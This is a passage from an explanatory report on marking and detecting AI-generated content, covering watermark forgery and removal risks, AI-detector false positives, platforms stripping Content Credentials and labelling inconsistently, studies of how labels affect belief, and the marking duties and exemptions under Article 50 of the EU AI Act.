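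Forgery is more dangerous for an honest writer. United Nations University describes ETH Zurich research, presented in 2024, in which attackers queried watermarked models and learned enough about the pattern to imitate it. They could put a false mark on human writing more than 80% of the time, for less than $50. This is a reason to treat a match as strong evidence rather than proof, although it doesn't show that Claude's mark is as easy to forge.

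Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, explains that if a mark survives editing, somebody can change a text's meaning without removing the mark. For example, a prankster could change "closed" to "open" in a marked notice that says a bridge is closed. The detector would still correctly report that Claude was involved, and readers might blame Claude for the dangerous version. A digital signature would reveal the change, but the prankster could delete the signature. Puccetti concludes that no single method is both hard to forge and hard to remove.

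People who don't want a watermark can also download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its internal numbers) and run it on their own computer. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* explains that the watermark is part of the software that picks the next word, not of the model itself. People who run that software themselves can leave the watermark out.

Some schemes put the mark in the model's weights instead. GaussMark, one of the text schemes in Dao and colleagues' study, adds a small keyed pattern to the weights that users can't easily switch off. But retraining an open-weight model on new data may damage the pattern, and developers have to be willing to add it. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* likewise says that the makers of many image-generation tools have little incentive to mark the images.

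### Marks in pictures and sound

Pictures have more room for a watermark than sentences do, because software can change millions of pixel values slightly without anyone noticing. In VideoSeal, one of the image schemes that Dao and colleagues tested, one neural network hides a string of bits in the picture and another reads it back. The test counts how many bits match the original string, much like counting green words. If the string has 100 bits, an unmarked picture should match about 50 by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. A match of 75 or more, at least five standard deviations above chance, would occur in about one in 3.5 million unmarked pictures if the bits behaved like fair coin tosses.

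Real pictures don't always give results as random as coin tosses. For the image watermark Stable Signature, 11.9% of keys had a false positive rate above 1.5% on the worst collection of pictures, although the target was 1%. Dao and colleagues did not test Google's image watermark, also called SynthID.

OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026, alongside Content Credentials, and now adds them to audio too. The two methods are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. A credential can record which tool made a file and when, but it is easily lost. OpenAI says that the watermark can survive some cropping and screenshots, but that heavy cropping, compression or added noise can make it undetectable. Its help pages give no survival rates, so it is hard to judge how often a watermark would survive several reposts.

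Anyone can upload a picture or sound file to OpenAI's public verification tool. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, explains that the tool reports on the credential and the watermark separately, so it may find a trusted credential and no watermark, or a watermark in a file that has lost its credential. For audio, clips of 10 to 60 seconds give the best results.

For the bridge, the tool could help with the resident's photograph but not with the video, because it doesn't accept video files. Its possible answers for the photograph support fairly modest conclusions:

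| Result | What a newspaper could write | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI signal found | An OpenAI tool probably processed this picture | Whether the tool created the whole scene or edited a real photograph |
| Nothing found | The tool found no OpenAI signal | Whether any AI made the picture, including OpenAI's |

A watermark in the photograph would be a good reason to ask the resident for the original file, but it would not prove that the bridge is still standing. If OpenAI's tool finds nothing, the newspaper has learned very little, because the tool doesn't cover pictures from other companies' models, including Google's, even though Google developed SynthID and uses it too. The newspaper would have to check with each company separately and would still miss pictures from generators that add no watermark.

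OpenAI does not offer its text detector to the public, but research and academic institutions can apply for access. OpenAI's reason for the restriction, as quoted by Rijo, is "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

### AI detectors, which have no key

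AI detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero work without help from the company that made the model. Developers train most of them on large collections of human and AI writing, so the software learns which features are more common in each. According to Anthropic, such software can detect habits of AI prose such as frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and overuse of the word "quietly". Other detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model.

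AI detectors cover much more text than watermark detectors. They can flag text from open-weight models, text from companies that add no watermark, and text generated before 2026. But they depend on AI writing remaining different from human writing, because they can't check for a signal that only one company could have added.

| | Watermark detector | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | A pattern tied to one secret key | Style and predictability |
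| What it covers | One company's marked output | Potentially any model's output |
| Why human writing gets flagged | It matches the key by chance, or somebody forged a mark | It resembles the AI writing in the training data |
| Where the false positive rate comes from | The key's known odds in some schemes, a test sample in others | Always a test sample |
| Who can use it | Mostly approved organisations | Usually anyone |

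In the best recent tests of AI detectors, error rates depended heavily on the sample. Graphite found low error rates on English articles, including AI articles it had generated itself. Visokay and colleagues tested an open Pangram model on more varied web pages, and it wrongly flagged human text at more than four times the rate its setting was supposed to allow.

Dao and colleagues found the same problem with SynthID-Text's trained detector on code. In both cases, the threshold was set using one kind of writing and the detector was then used on another. This problem is particularly hard to avoid with AI detectors, because they have no watermark key from which to calculate the odds of a false positive and must rely on sample text instead.

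Dao and colleagues also summarise what the detectors' own developers report. GPTZero's false positive rate is highest on short documents. Pangram 4 classes some human-written peer reviews that people have polished with AI as AI-generated. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the label means that AI wrote the review or only that AI altered it, which "AI-generated" doesn't specify. Watermarks have the same difficulty with heavily edited text.

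Some older detectors were much more likely to flag essays by non-native English speakers. Nemecek and colleagues explain that people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably, which some detectors treat as a sign of AI. Watermark detectors don't score style this way, although marks may be harder to find in some languages than in others. OpenAI withdrew its own AI detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

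### Using a result to accuse a person

An error rate that is tolerable for estimating AI's share of the web can be unacceptable for judging one student or job applicant. The correction for false positives that Visokay and colleagues applied to a total can't be applied to a single accusation.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. If its detector performs as the Pangram model did in English, missing 27% of AI text and flagging 4.5% of human text, it will flag about 73 of the AI essays and about 40 of the 900 human ones. More than a third of the students it flags will be innocent. If the false positive rate really is 1%, the detector will flag 9 innocent students, about 11% of those flagged. Student essays differ from web pages, so both rates may be wrong for them, and the university usually can't find out which is closer.

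A keyed mark can provide much stronger evidence. If the university accepted only matches as unlikely as the one in the council's 200-word statement, it would expect a false match in about one of every hundred batches of 900 human essays, assuming the company's key is not one of the bad ones. If the scheme's odds can be calculated, they also don't depend on whether a student writes plainly or learned English late. A match from a detector calibrated on sample text deserves less trust, even though it also uses a key. Dao and colleagues recommend against using such detectors when a false positive would have serious consequences.

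Neither a watermark check nor an AI detector measures how much of the work a student did. If a student writes an essay in Romanian and has Claude translate it, the English version should carry a genuine watermark, because Claude generated every English word. The university would need to see the Romanian draft to judge the student's contribution, and whether the student had cheated would depend on its rules about translation.

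## What platforms remove and display, and what readers conclude

When the resident posts the signed photograph of the fallen bridge, the platform compresses it, saves it in several sizes and sends each viewer one of these copies instead of the file that the phone signed. The platform also decides which facts about the original file to display. In diplomatics, this means that it controls a stage of the document's transmission. It is usually the only party that has both the uploaded file and the copy on the viewer's screen.

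### What survives an upload

Once compressed, a picture no longer matches the hash in the phone's Content Credential. A platform could solve this by adding its own signed record of the compression, but most platforms delete the credential instead.

In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 pictures and videos with ten AI tools, posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the signed records and metadata were missing from the downloads, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still detect their own signals. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, both as metadata and as a Content Credential.

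An AI-generated picture that starts out with a credential and a watermark would typically fare like this:

| Step | Content Credential | Watermark | Platform's AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Intact, so the platform can read it | Readable if the platform has the right detector | None yet |
| Compression | Usually gone | Usually survives | Appears beside the picture, not in the file |
| Resharing on the same platform | Gone | Usually survives | Stays if the platform carries it over |
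| Download and upload elsewhere | Gone, unless the first platform signed its copy | Often survives, but repeated compression may weaken it | Gone, unless the first platform wrote it into the file |
| Screenshot | Gone | May survive | Survives only if it is in the frame, where anyone can crop it out |

When a platform replaces a credential with a label, it has examined the original file, and viewers have to trust its account of what it found. The label works somewhat like the vidimus in which bishops certified a copy of Rudolf's charter. Unlike the bishops' seals, which stayed on the copy, most platforms' labels are lost when somebody downloads the picture. TikTok's signed downloads are closer to a certified copy.

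Deleting everything does protect sources, but a platform could also do that by redacting names and locations and keeping the statement about AI.

Credentials are rare on ordinary websites too. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, which tracks images mainly from news sites, found credentials on 15 of 6,845 images in mid-2026. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing. The signers were OpenAI, Adobe, Canva and IPTC itself, none of them camera makers. These figures don't show how many images had lost a credential, because most of the images probably never had one.

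Website owners can avoid some of these losses. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* reports that since February 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, has let its customers keep credentials when it resizes their images.

### Finding a lost record again

A deleted credential may still exist somewhere else. According to the AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026), the Microsoft report by Young and colleagues proposes combining signed records with watermarks and fingerprints, so that software can reattach a record that a platform has removed. For the bridge photograph, recovery would work like this:

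1. Before the resident posts the photograph, an editing program hides an identifier in the pixels as a watermark, or computes a fingerprint of the picture. It signs a new manifest and stores a copy in an online repository.
2. The platform deletes the manifest from the file.
3. A reader's checking tool extracts the identifier from the platform's copy, or computes the copy's fingerprint, and sends it to a lookup service.
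4. The service returns the stored manifest. The tool checks the signature and shows the reader the signed preview picture.

The watermark and the fingerprint tolerate small changes, so both may still match a copy that somebody has edited to add a crack to the bridge. To notice the edit, the reader has to compare the copy with the preview, which is possible only if the signer included one.

Fingerprints also produce wrong matches in a large repository. Suppose a fingerprint has 64 bits and the service accepts up to 10 differences, to allow for compression. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the chance that two unrelated pictures matched would be

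p = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 10)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in 100 million,

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. With a billion pictures in the repository, each lookup would return about ten wrong ones. Real pictures have skies and horizons in common, so the true number would probably be higher. A stricter limit would reduce the wrong matches but miss more compressed copies.

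A watermark with a unique identifier avoids this problem, but a forger might copy it onto another picture to make that picture appear to have a genuine photograph's history. A watermark that identifies only the company behind an AI tool can't lead to a particular record.

### How often platforms label AI content

Platforms mostly look for signals that AI companies have added to files. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, that said they relied on signatures or metadata. Pinterest also said it used AI detectors for images without obvious markers.

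In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

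Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025 on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Test | Items | Platforms | Result |
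|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | 1 video | 8 | 1 platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 169 labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% of images |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads | 4 | 36 labelled (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

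Many of the failures in March came from incompatible metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's AI tool recorded AI use in ordinary IPTC metadata, while OpenAI and Google recorded it in a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn appeared to read only C2PA, so it labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Instagram appeared to read only the IPTC field. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA statements. IPTC recommends that AI companies record AI use in both places.

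By September, Instagram was labelling files from OpenAI and Google, so it had presumably started reading C2PA or another of their signals. This probably explains much of its rise from 14% to 82%, but the two tests used different tools and the second included only 17 files on Instagram.

YouTube added an internal detection system in May 2026. In September it labelled a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal, yet missed an OpenAI video with a valid Content Credential. Creators can remove labels that the internal system applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This is sensible because a detector is more likely than a signed record to be wrong about an honest creator's video.

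TikTok moved from general membership of C2PA to its steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had by then labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using credentials, watermarks and creators' own disclosures. That total doesn't show what share of AI content TikTok catches. In the September test, TikTok missed both OpenAI files, although a public checking tool could read the credentials in both.

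Platforms label a smaller share of the posts that people encounter in practice than of controlled uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for risky topics and found 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fabrications that could pass as genuine. Only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Platforms probably label controlled uploads more often because the researchers left the signals intact, while someone who wants to deceive can remove them or use a tool that adds none.

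A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a post is genuine. Of the 400 posts sampled, 43 (11%) were deepfakes. Excluding the 14 labelled deepfakes leaves 386 posts, of which 29 (7.5%) were deepfakes.

### What the labels mean

Meta learned how much a label's wording matters in 2024, when photographers found Instagram's new "Made with AI" label on real photographs. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) shows an Istanbul street scene that received the label after someone used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust.

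The label also depended on which tool a photographer chose. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) explains that removing a rubbish bin with Generative Fill triggered the label, but removing it with the older Content-Aware Fill did not. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, replied that "it's just the metadata on the image", according to TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*.

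Mosseri's explanation was accurate, since an AI tool had altered these files. The mistake was to label partly AI-edited pictures with a phrase that most people would take to mean that AI had made the whole picture. After the backlash, Meta changed the label to "AI info". The new wording is harder to call false, but it gives viewers less information. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* criticizes the label for still appearing on lightly edited photographs.

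Most of the wordings below come from Rijsbosch and colleagues' survey of the four platforms in August 2026.

| Label | Platform | Source of the information | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI info" | Instagram | The creator or an automatic check | Some use of AI, to an unstated extent |
| "Made with AI" | X | The creator or an automatic check | Some use of AI, although the wording suggests more |
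| "Made with Grok Imagine" | X | X's own AI tool | The AI-processing claim, with a named system |
| "Creator labeled as AI-generated" | TikTok | The account holder | The AI-processing claim, on the creator's word |
| "Contains AI-generated media" | TikTok | An automatic check | The AI-processing claim for at least part of the post |
| "Made with AI", with "Info from OpenAI" | YouTube | A signal from the named company | The AI-processing claim, with a named source |
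| "Captured with a camera" | YouTube | C2PA metadata | The capture claim |

Only the last label could help the resident's genuine photograph, if YouTube offered it for pictures as well as videos. Like the phone's signature, it would not show that the bridge really fell.

The placement of AI labels matters as well as their wording. TikTok and X show all their labels directly on the post, but Instagram shows only 60% there and YouTube 82%. Viewers have to open the description to find the rest.

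Instagram also has a label for whole accounts. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and will recommend accounts less often if they feature AI-generated people without using the label. The policy concerns the person in the pictures, although the new name seems to deny that a person runs the account. A human may well be choosing the pictures and writing the captions.

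### Whether labels help people judge what is true

In surveys, labels on misleading AI images reduce belief. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in all. Each person saw one post, with or without a label, containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Labels lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 would move an average viewer to about the 40th percentile of people who saw no label.

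The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, the largest drop was 0.34, for a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people. But every post in these experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether labels improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious.

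Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, designed an experiment that could tell the difference. They showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Half the claims were true, and half of each kind came with an AI image. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels of which some were wrong. Compared with the group without labels, the other two did as follows:

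| Claim and image | Correct answers when labels were present |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false. At least for false claims, they also seem to have taken the lack of a label as a sign that the claim was true. Even the intended benefit was small. For false claims with AI images, people answered correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.

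To measure overall judgement, the researchers used

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims that a person believes, F is the share of false claims that they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who can't tell true claims from false ones scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false. This difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers also had to write the true captions for AI images themselves, because they found too few real examples.

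Larger samples support the finding about true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels reduced belief in posts with AI images and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. According to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, a study of science posts found that AI labels lowered trust in correct information but could make false information more credible. It is too early to treat the effect on false information as general, because labels in the image experiments reduced belief in false claims too.

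Studies of text also disagree about how much labels matter. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of UK adults and found that AI labels lowered perceived accuracy but had little other effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy arguments were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, notes that these arguments moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points, although most participants believed the labels.

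These results may conflict less than they appear to. An image works as evidence that something happened, so a viewer who learns that AI made it has a reason to doubt the event. But an argument about whether colleges should pay student athletes can be just as good if AI wrote it.

#### Unlabelled posts

People who expect platforms to label AI content may trust unlabelled posts more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect* with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each user saw 12 posts, half of them with AI images, and judged whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had labels. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.05.

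In the experiments with 11,044 people, partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study of headlines, by Altay and Gilardi, that found no such effect. The effect may be specific to images, or too small for some studies to detect.

A small gain in belief for each unlabelled post can still matter because so many posts have no label. Science Feedback's fact-checkers found AI images or video in 24% of misleading TikTok posts. If platforms label a third of those AI posts, about 8 of every 100 misleading posts have a label. On the German figures, those 8 would lose about 2.2 standard deviations of belief in total, and the other 92 would gain about 5. Labelling would then increase total belief in misleading posts, although it would also increase belief in genuine posts without labels.

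This calculation probably overstates the harm. A quarter of the posts in the German experiment's labelled groups had labels, a larger share than most people see in their feeds, so the spillover may be weaker in real use. But the calculation shows that a label can work as intended on the posts that have it and still do harm overall.

#### More detailed labels

There is less evidence on whether fuller provenance information improves people's judgement. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested labels with three levels of detail on 105 people. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but did not change how people engaged with the images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an earlier study by Feng and colleagues in which people confused the credibility of a provenance record with the credibility of the media itself. Someone who sees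 a newspaper's valid signature on a photograph might therefore wrongly conclude that the photograph is accurate.

Labels may also discourage honest disclosure. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that disclosure can reduce a post's likes and comments, though people react differently when AI has only enhanced something a person made. But in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post. If disclosure does reduce engagement, creators who admit using AI lose part of their audience to those who don't disclose it.

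### Calling real footage fake

A politician caught on camera can now claim that AI made the recording. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether this works in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Claiming that a story was misinformation raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal in text, but had little effect when they had seen it on video.

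That finding may not last. The experiments predate today's video generators, when people had more reason to think video was hard to fake. As people become familiar with convincing fakes, false denials may work as well against video as they do against text.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed reactions to a tweet in a case from Sudan. In the tweet, a public figure named Ardol claimed that a recording was AI-generated and argued that voice samples were easy to obtain. Most commenters who discussed the claim rejected it. They thought the recording's inside jokes and local jargon were too sophisticated for AI at the time. This argument is reasonable for older models but gets weaker as models improve. The commenters were also not a random sample of the public, and the study found that their support for the speaker may have influenced their judgement.

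Platforms can make it harder to rebut a false claim that a real photograph is fake. If the resident's photograph embarrasses the council, an official could call it AI-generated and point out that the copy online has no credential. An "AI info" label would make the accusation more convincing, even if the resident had only edited out a speck of dust. The resident could give a newspaper the original file with the phone's signature, but people who saw only the platform's copy would have no signature to check.

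## Which layers the law requires to be marked

Until 2 August 2026, AI companies and platforms in the EU largely decided for themselves which content to mark. Since then, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has made some marking compulsory. It deals mainly with the content layer. It affects accounts only when an AI system interacts with people, and it doesn't require cameras to sign what they record.

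Two documents explain how to comply with Article 50. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), drafted by independent experts, turns the article into technical commitments for companies that choose to sign it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission reads the law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

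The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July but left formal adoption until translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By 5 November it was offering the guidelines in 23 languages.

### Providers mark output and deployers tell readers

Article 50 gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.

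| Who | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The system interacts directly with people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Provider | The system generates or alters pictures, video, sound or text | Put a machine-readable mark in the output and make it detectable |
| Deployer | The output is a deepfake | Tell viewers that AI generated or altered it |
| Deployer | The output is text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Tell readers that AI generated or altered it |

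The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and that someone could mistake for authentic or truthful content. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented bridge can be a deepfake. Content can meet the definition even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

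Suppose a construction company generates a video of a bridge collapsing and posts it as news. The provider of the video generator must put a hidden mark in the file, and the company must label the video. Viewers must be able to see the label without special tools or extra clicks, so the hidden mark isn't enough. A label that viewers can see only by opening the description, like some on YouTube and Instagram, would probably not be enough either.

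If the resident from the earlier example makes the same video in a personal capacity, only the provider has a duty. Under the guidelines, the deployer rules do not cover deepfakes that individuals post on social media for private purposes. The resident would have to label the video only if posting it were a professional activity, for example because the account regularly earned money.

The platform showing the video isn't a deployer either if it only distributes other people's content. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't compel them to. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms can use prominent markings as one measure to reduce systemic risks. Viewers may therefore never see the lawful mark on a private person's deepfake.

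The duty to reveal AI interactions comes closest to regulating accounts. According to the guidelines, providers must design AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. This requires more than World's AgentKit provides, which shows that an agent acts for a unique human but not who that human is. However, the duty covers direct exchanges, such as a bot replying to a user, and doesn't require every account holder to prove that they are human.

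### When one machine-readable layer is not enough

Article 50 requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that no single method currently meets all four requirements for pictures, video, sound or text in a structured file. Signatories therefore have to mark such content with two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

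| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, video or sound | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Yes | Yes, unless it is very short |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | No | Yes |
| Plain text of fewer than 200 tokens | No | No |
| Output that can't leave a closed product, such as a car's navigation system | One layer is enough | One layer is enough |

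The Code allows a single layer for plain text on the grounds that it can't carry metadata. This slightly overstates the problem, since version 2.3 of C2PA can store a manifest in invisible characters. The 200-token limit, however, rests on an optimistic view of watermarks. Bontcheva and colleagues say that watermarks work with "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, but in Nemecek and colleagues' test, the open-source version of SynthID-Text missed most marked texts of that length.

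A provider may also use a different method, or just one, if it can prove that the result is at least as good. Fingerprints and logs of past output are optional and can't replace the other layers. Under the guidelines, the marking duty doesn't cover some output, including computer code and messages that only machines read.

The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. The C2PA standard only recommends timestamps, while the Code requires one whenever the time is available to the system.

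#### Checking the marks

Signatories must also provide tools, normally free of charge, that let people detect the marks. If the general public may see the output, they must have access to the tool. Signatories may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because these detectors are less accurate.

A tool must report which kind of mark it found, as far as feasible. On request, it must also issue a signed result containing a hash of the item, the time and an identifier for the tool. A newspaper could keep this result with its copy of a suspicious picture so that others could later confirm which file the newspaper tested.

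At present, the newspaper has to try several companies' tools. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could share a detector, let one tool query the others, or add a public signpost that shows which detector to use. With a signpost, the newspaper wouldn't have to try every company's tool unless somebody had removed both the signpost and the metadata.

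Signatories to the Code have to demonstrate "low error rates", but the Code sets no maximum. They also have to test their marks against compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks, mostly with their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The experts judged that AI detectors that work without a mark are too immature to satisfy the law, so these are optional.

#### Who has signed, and when older systems had to comply

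By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed one or both halves of the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 signatories of the half on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI, the developer of Grok. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act, but they have to show by other means that their marks are adequate.

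A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and the higher of the two is the limit for large companies.

The extra four months applied only to the provider's marking duty, so deployers had to label new deepfakes from 2 August. Nobody has to mark or label a deepfake made before that date, so older unmarked AI pictures will keep circulating lawfully.

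### The exemption for assistive editing

Providers don't have to mark output when the AI only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission gives examples of output that is exempt and output that must be marked.

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text |
| Translating a text | Rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change |
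| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Minor cropping or colour correction | Replacing a face |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Generating a realistic video of an event that never happened |

Whether an edit must be marked depends on whether it changes the picture's meaning, whatever type of software is used. Under these examples, a photographer who used generative AI to remove a spot left by a dirty lens would not need a mark, although Instagram labelled real photographs "Made with AI" for edits of this kind in 2024. If the same tool erased a crack from the bridge, the provider would have to mark the picture.

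The provider's software often can't distinguish these edits, because their meaning depends on the caption and how the picture is used. Removing a bystander is harmless in a picture of a bridge but not in one used as proof of who was there.

The Commission's draft guidelines required marks for AI translation and colourisation, according to Covington, but the final version exempts both. Both exemptions are doubtful. Translation is a candidate for exemption because it should preserve the meaning, but the AI chooses every word, and a mistranslated safety warning can be dangerous. Colourisation software has to invent colours that the original picture never recorded.

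### The exemption for editorial responsibility

Under the second exemption, a deployer needn't label AI-written text on a matter of public interest if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. An article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label.

The guidelines set conditions that rule out a token check:

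- The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to examine the substance, which includes checking facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough.
- Somebody must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and readers must be able to find their identity and contact details easily.
- If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

Suppose the council uses a chatbot to draft its notice about the fallen bridge. The notice needs no label if an official checks the closure dates and the council takes responsibility for it, but the council has to label it if an agent writes and posts it with no human review. The guidelines treat a meteorological institute's storm warnings the same way.

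This exemption considers who answers for the text instead of how it was made. In the terms of diplomatics, it puts the author ahead of the document's genesis. That suits a notice whose value depends on the council's authority and on whether the dates are right. It also avoids the risk that an AI label would lead some people to ignore a carefully checked warning.

The weakness is that readers can't see the review. Bontcheva and colleagues ask organisations without existing editorial procedures to describe their process and name who is responsible, but not to document the review of each text. Readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a human, drafted by AI and properly reviewed, or drafted by AI and published illegally, though they can contact the responsible editor in all three cases.

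The exemption does not cover deepfakes. A newspaper still has to label a realistic AI video of the collapse, even if an editor approves it. The difference is reasonable because an editor's approval doesn't turn generated footage into a recording. Works that are obviously artistic, satirical or fictional need only a less intrusive disclosure, such as a note in the credits.

### Whether the marks and exemptions fit together

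The two exemptions apply to different duties, with odd results. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, argues that the rule and the way companies comply with it have opposite effects. Anthropic watermarks Claude's output even when a user asks only for proofreading, which the law exempts, while a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a label.

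Translation supports the criticism much better than the email does, because a short or lightly corrected text carries little or no detectable mark. A long translation by Claude should carry a strong mark, yet the final guidelines require none. The exemption doesn't forbid Anthropic to add one.

Much of the mismatch is hard to avoid, because a provider has to mark text before anyone knows how it will be used. When Claude drafts the council's notice, Anthropic can't know whether an official will check it or whether the council will publish it, but the council knows both when it decides whether to add a label. So it makes sense to give the provider a broad duty to mark text and the deployer a narrower duty to inform readers.

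Publishers can follow the rules and still be accused of hiding their use of AI. For example, a journalist with access to Anthropic's detector might find a watermark in the council's unlabelled notice and accuse the council, although it had no duty to disclose that it used AI. Detection tools could prevent some of these disputes by displaying a note that a mark doesn't show who is responsible for a text or whether the law required a label. According to the guidelines, marking focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content".

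There is also a risk of too many labels. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google's head of EU government affairs warns that overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear context. Google has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the experiments on labels lend the concern some support. They are also a reason to keep the editorial exemption, which keeps labels off a lot of text that somebody has checked.

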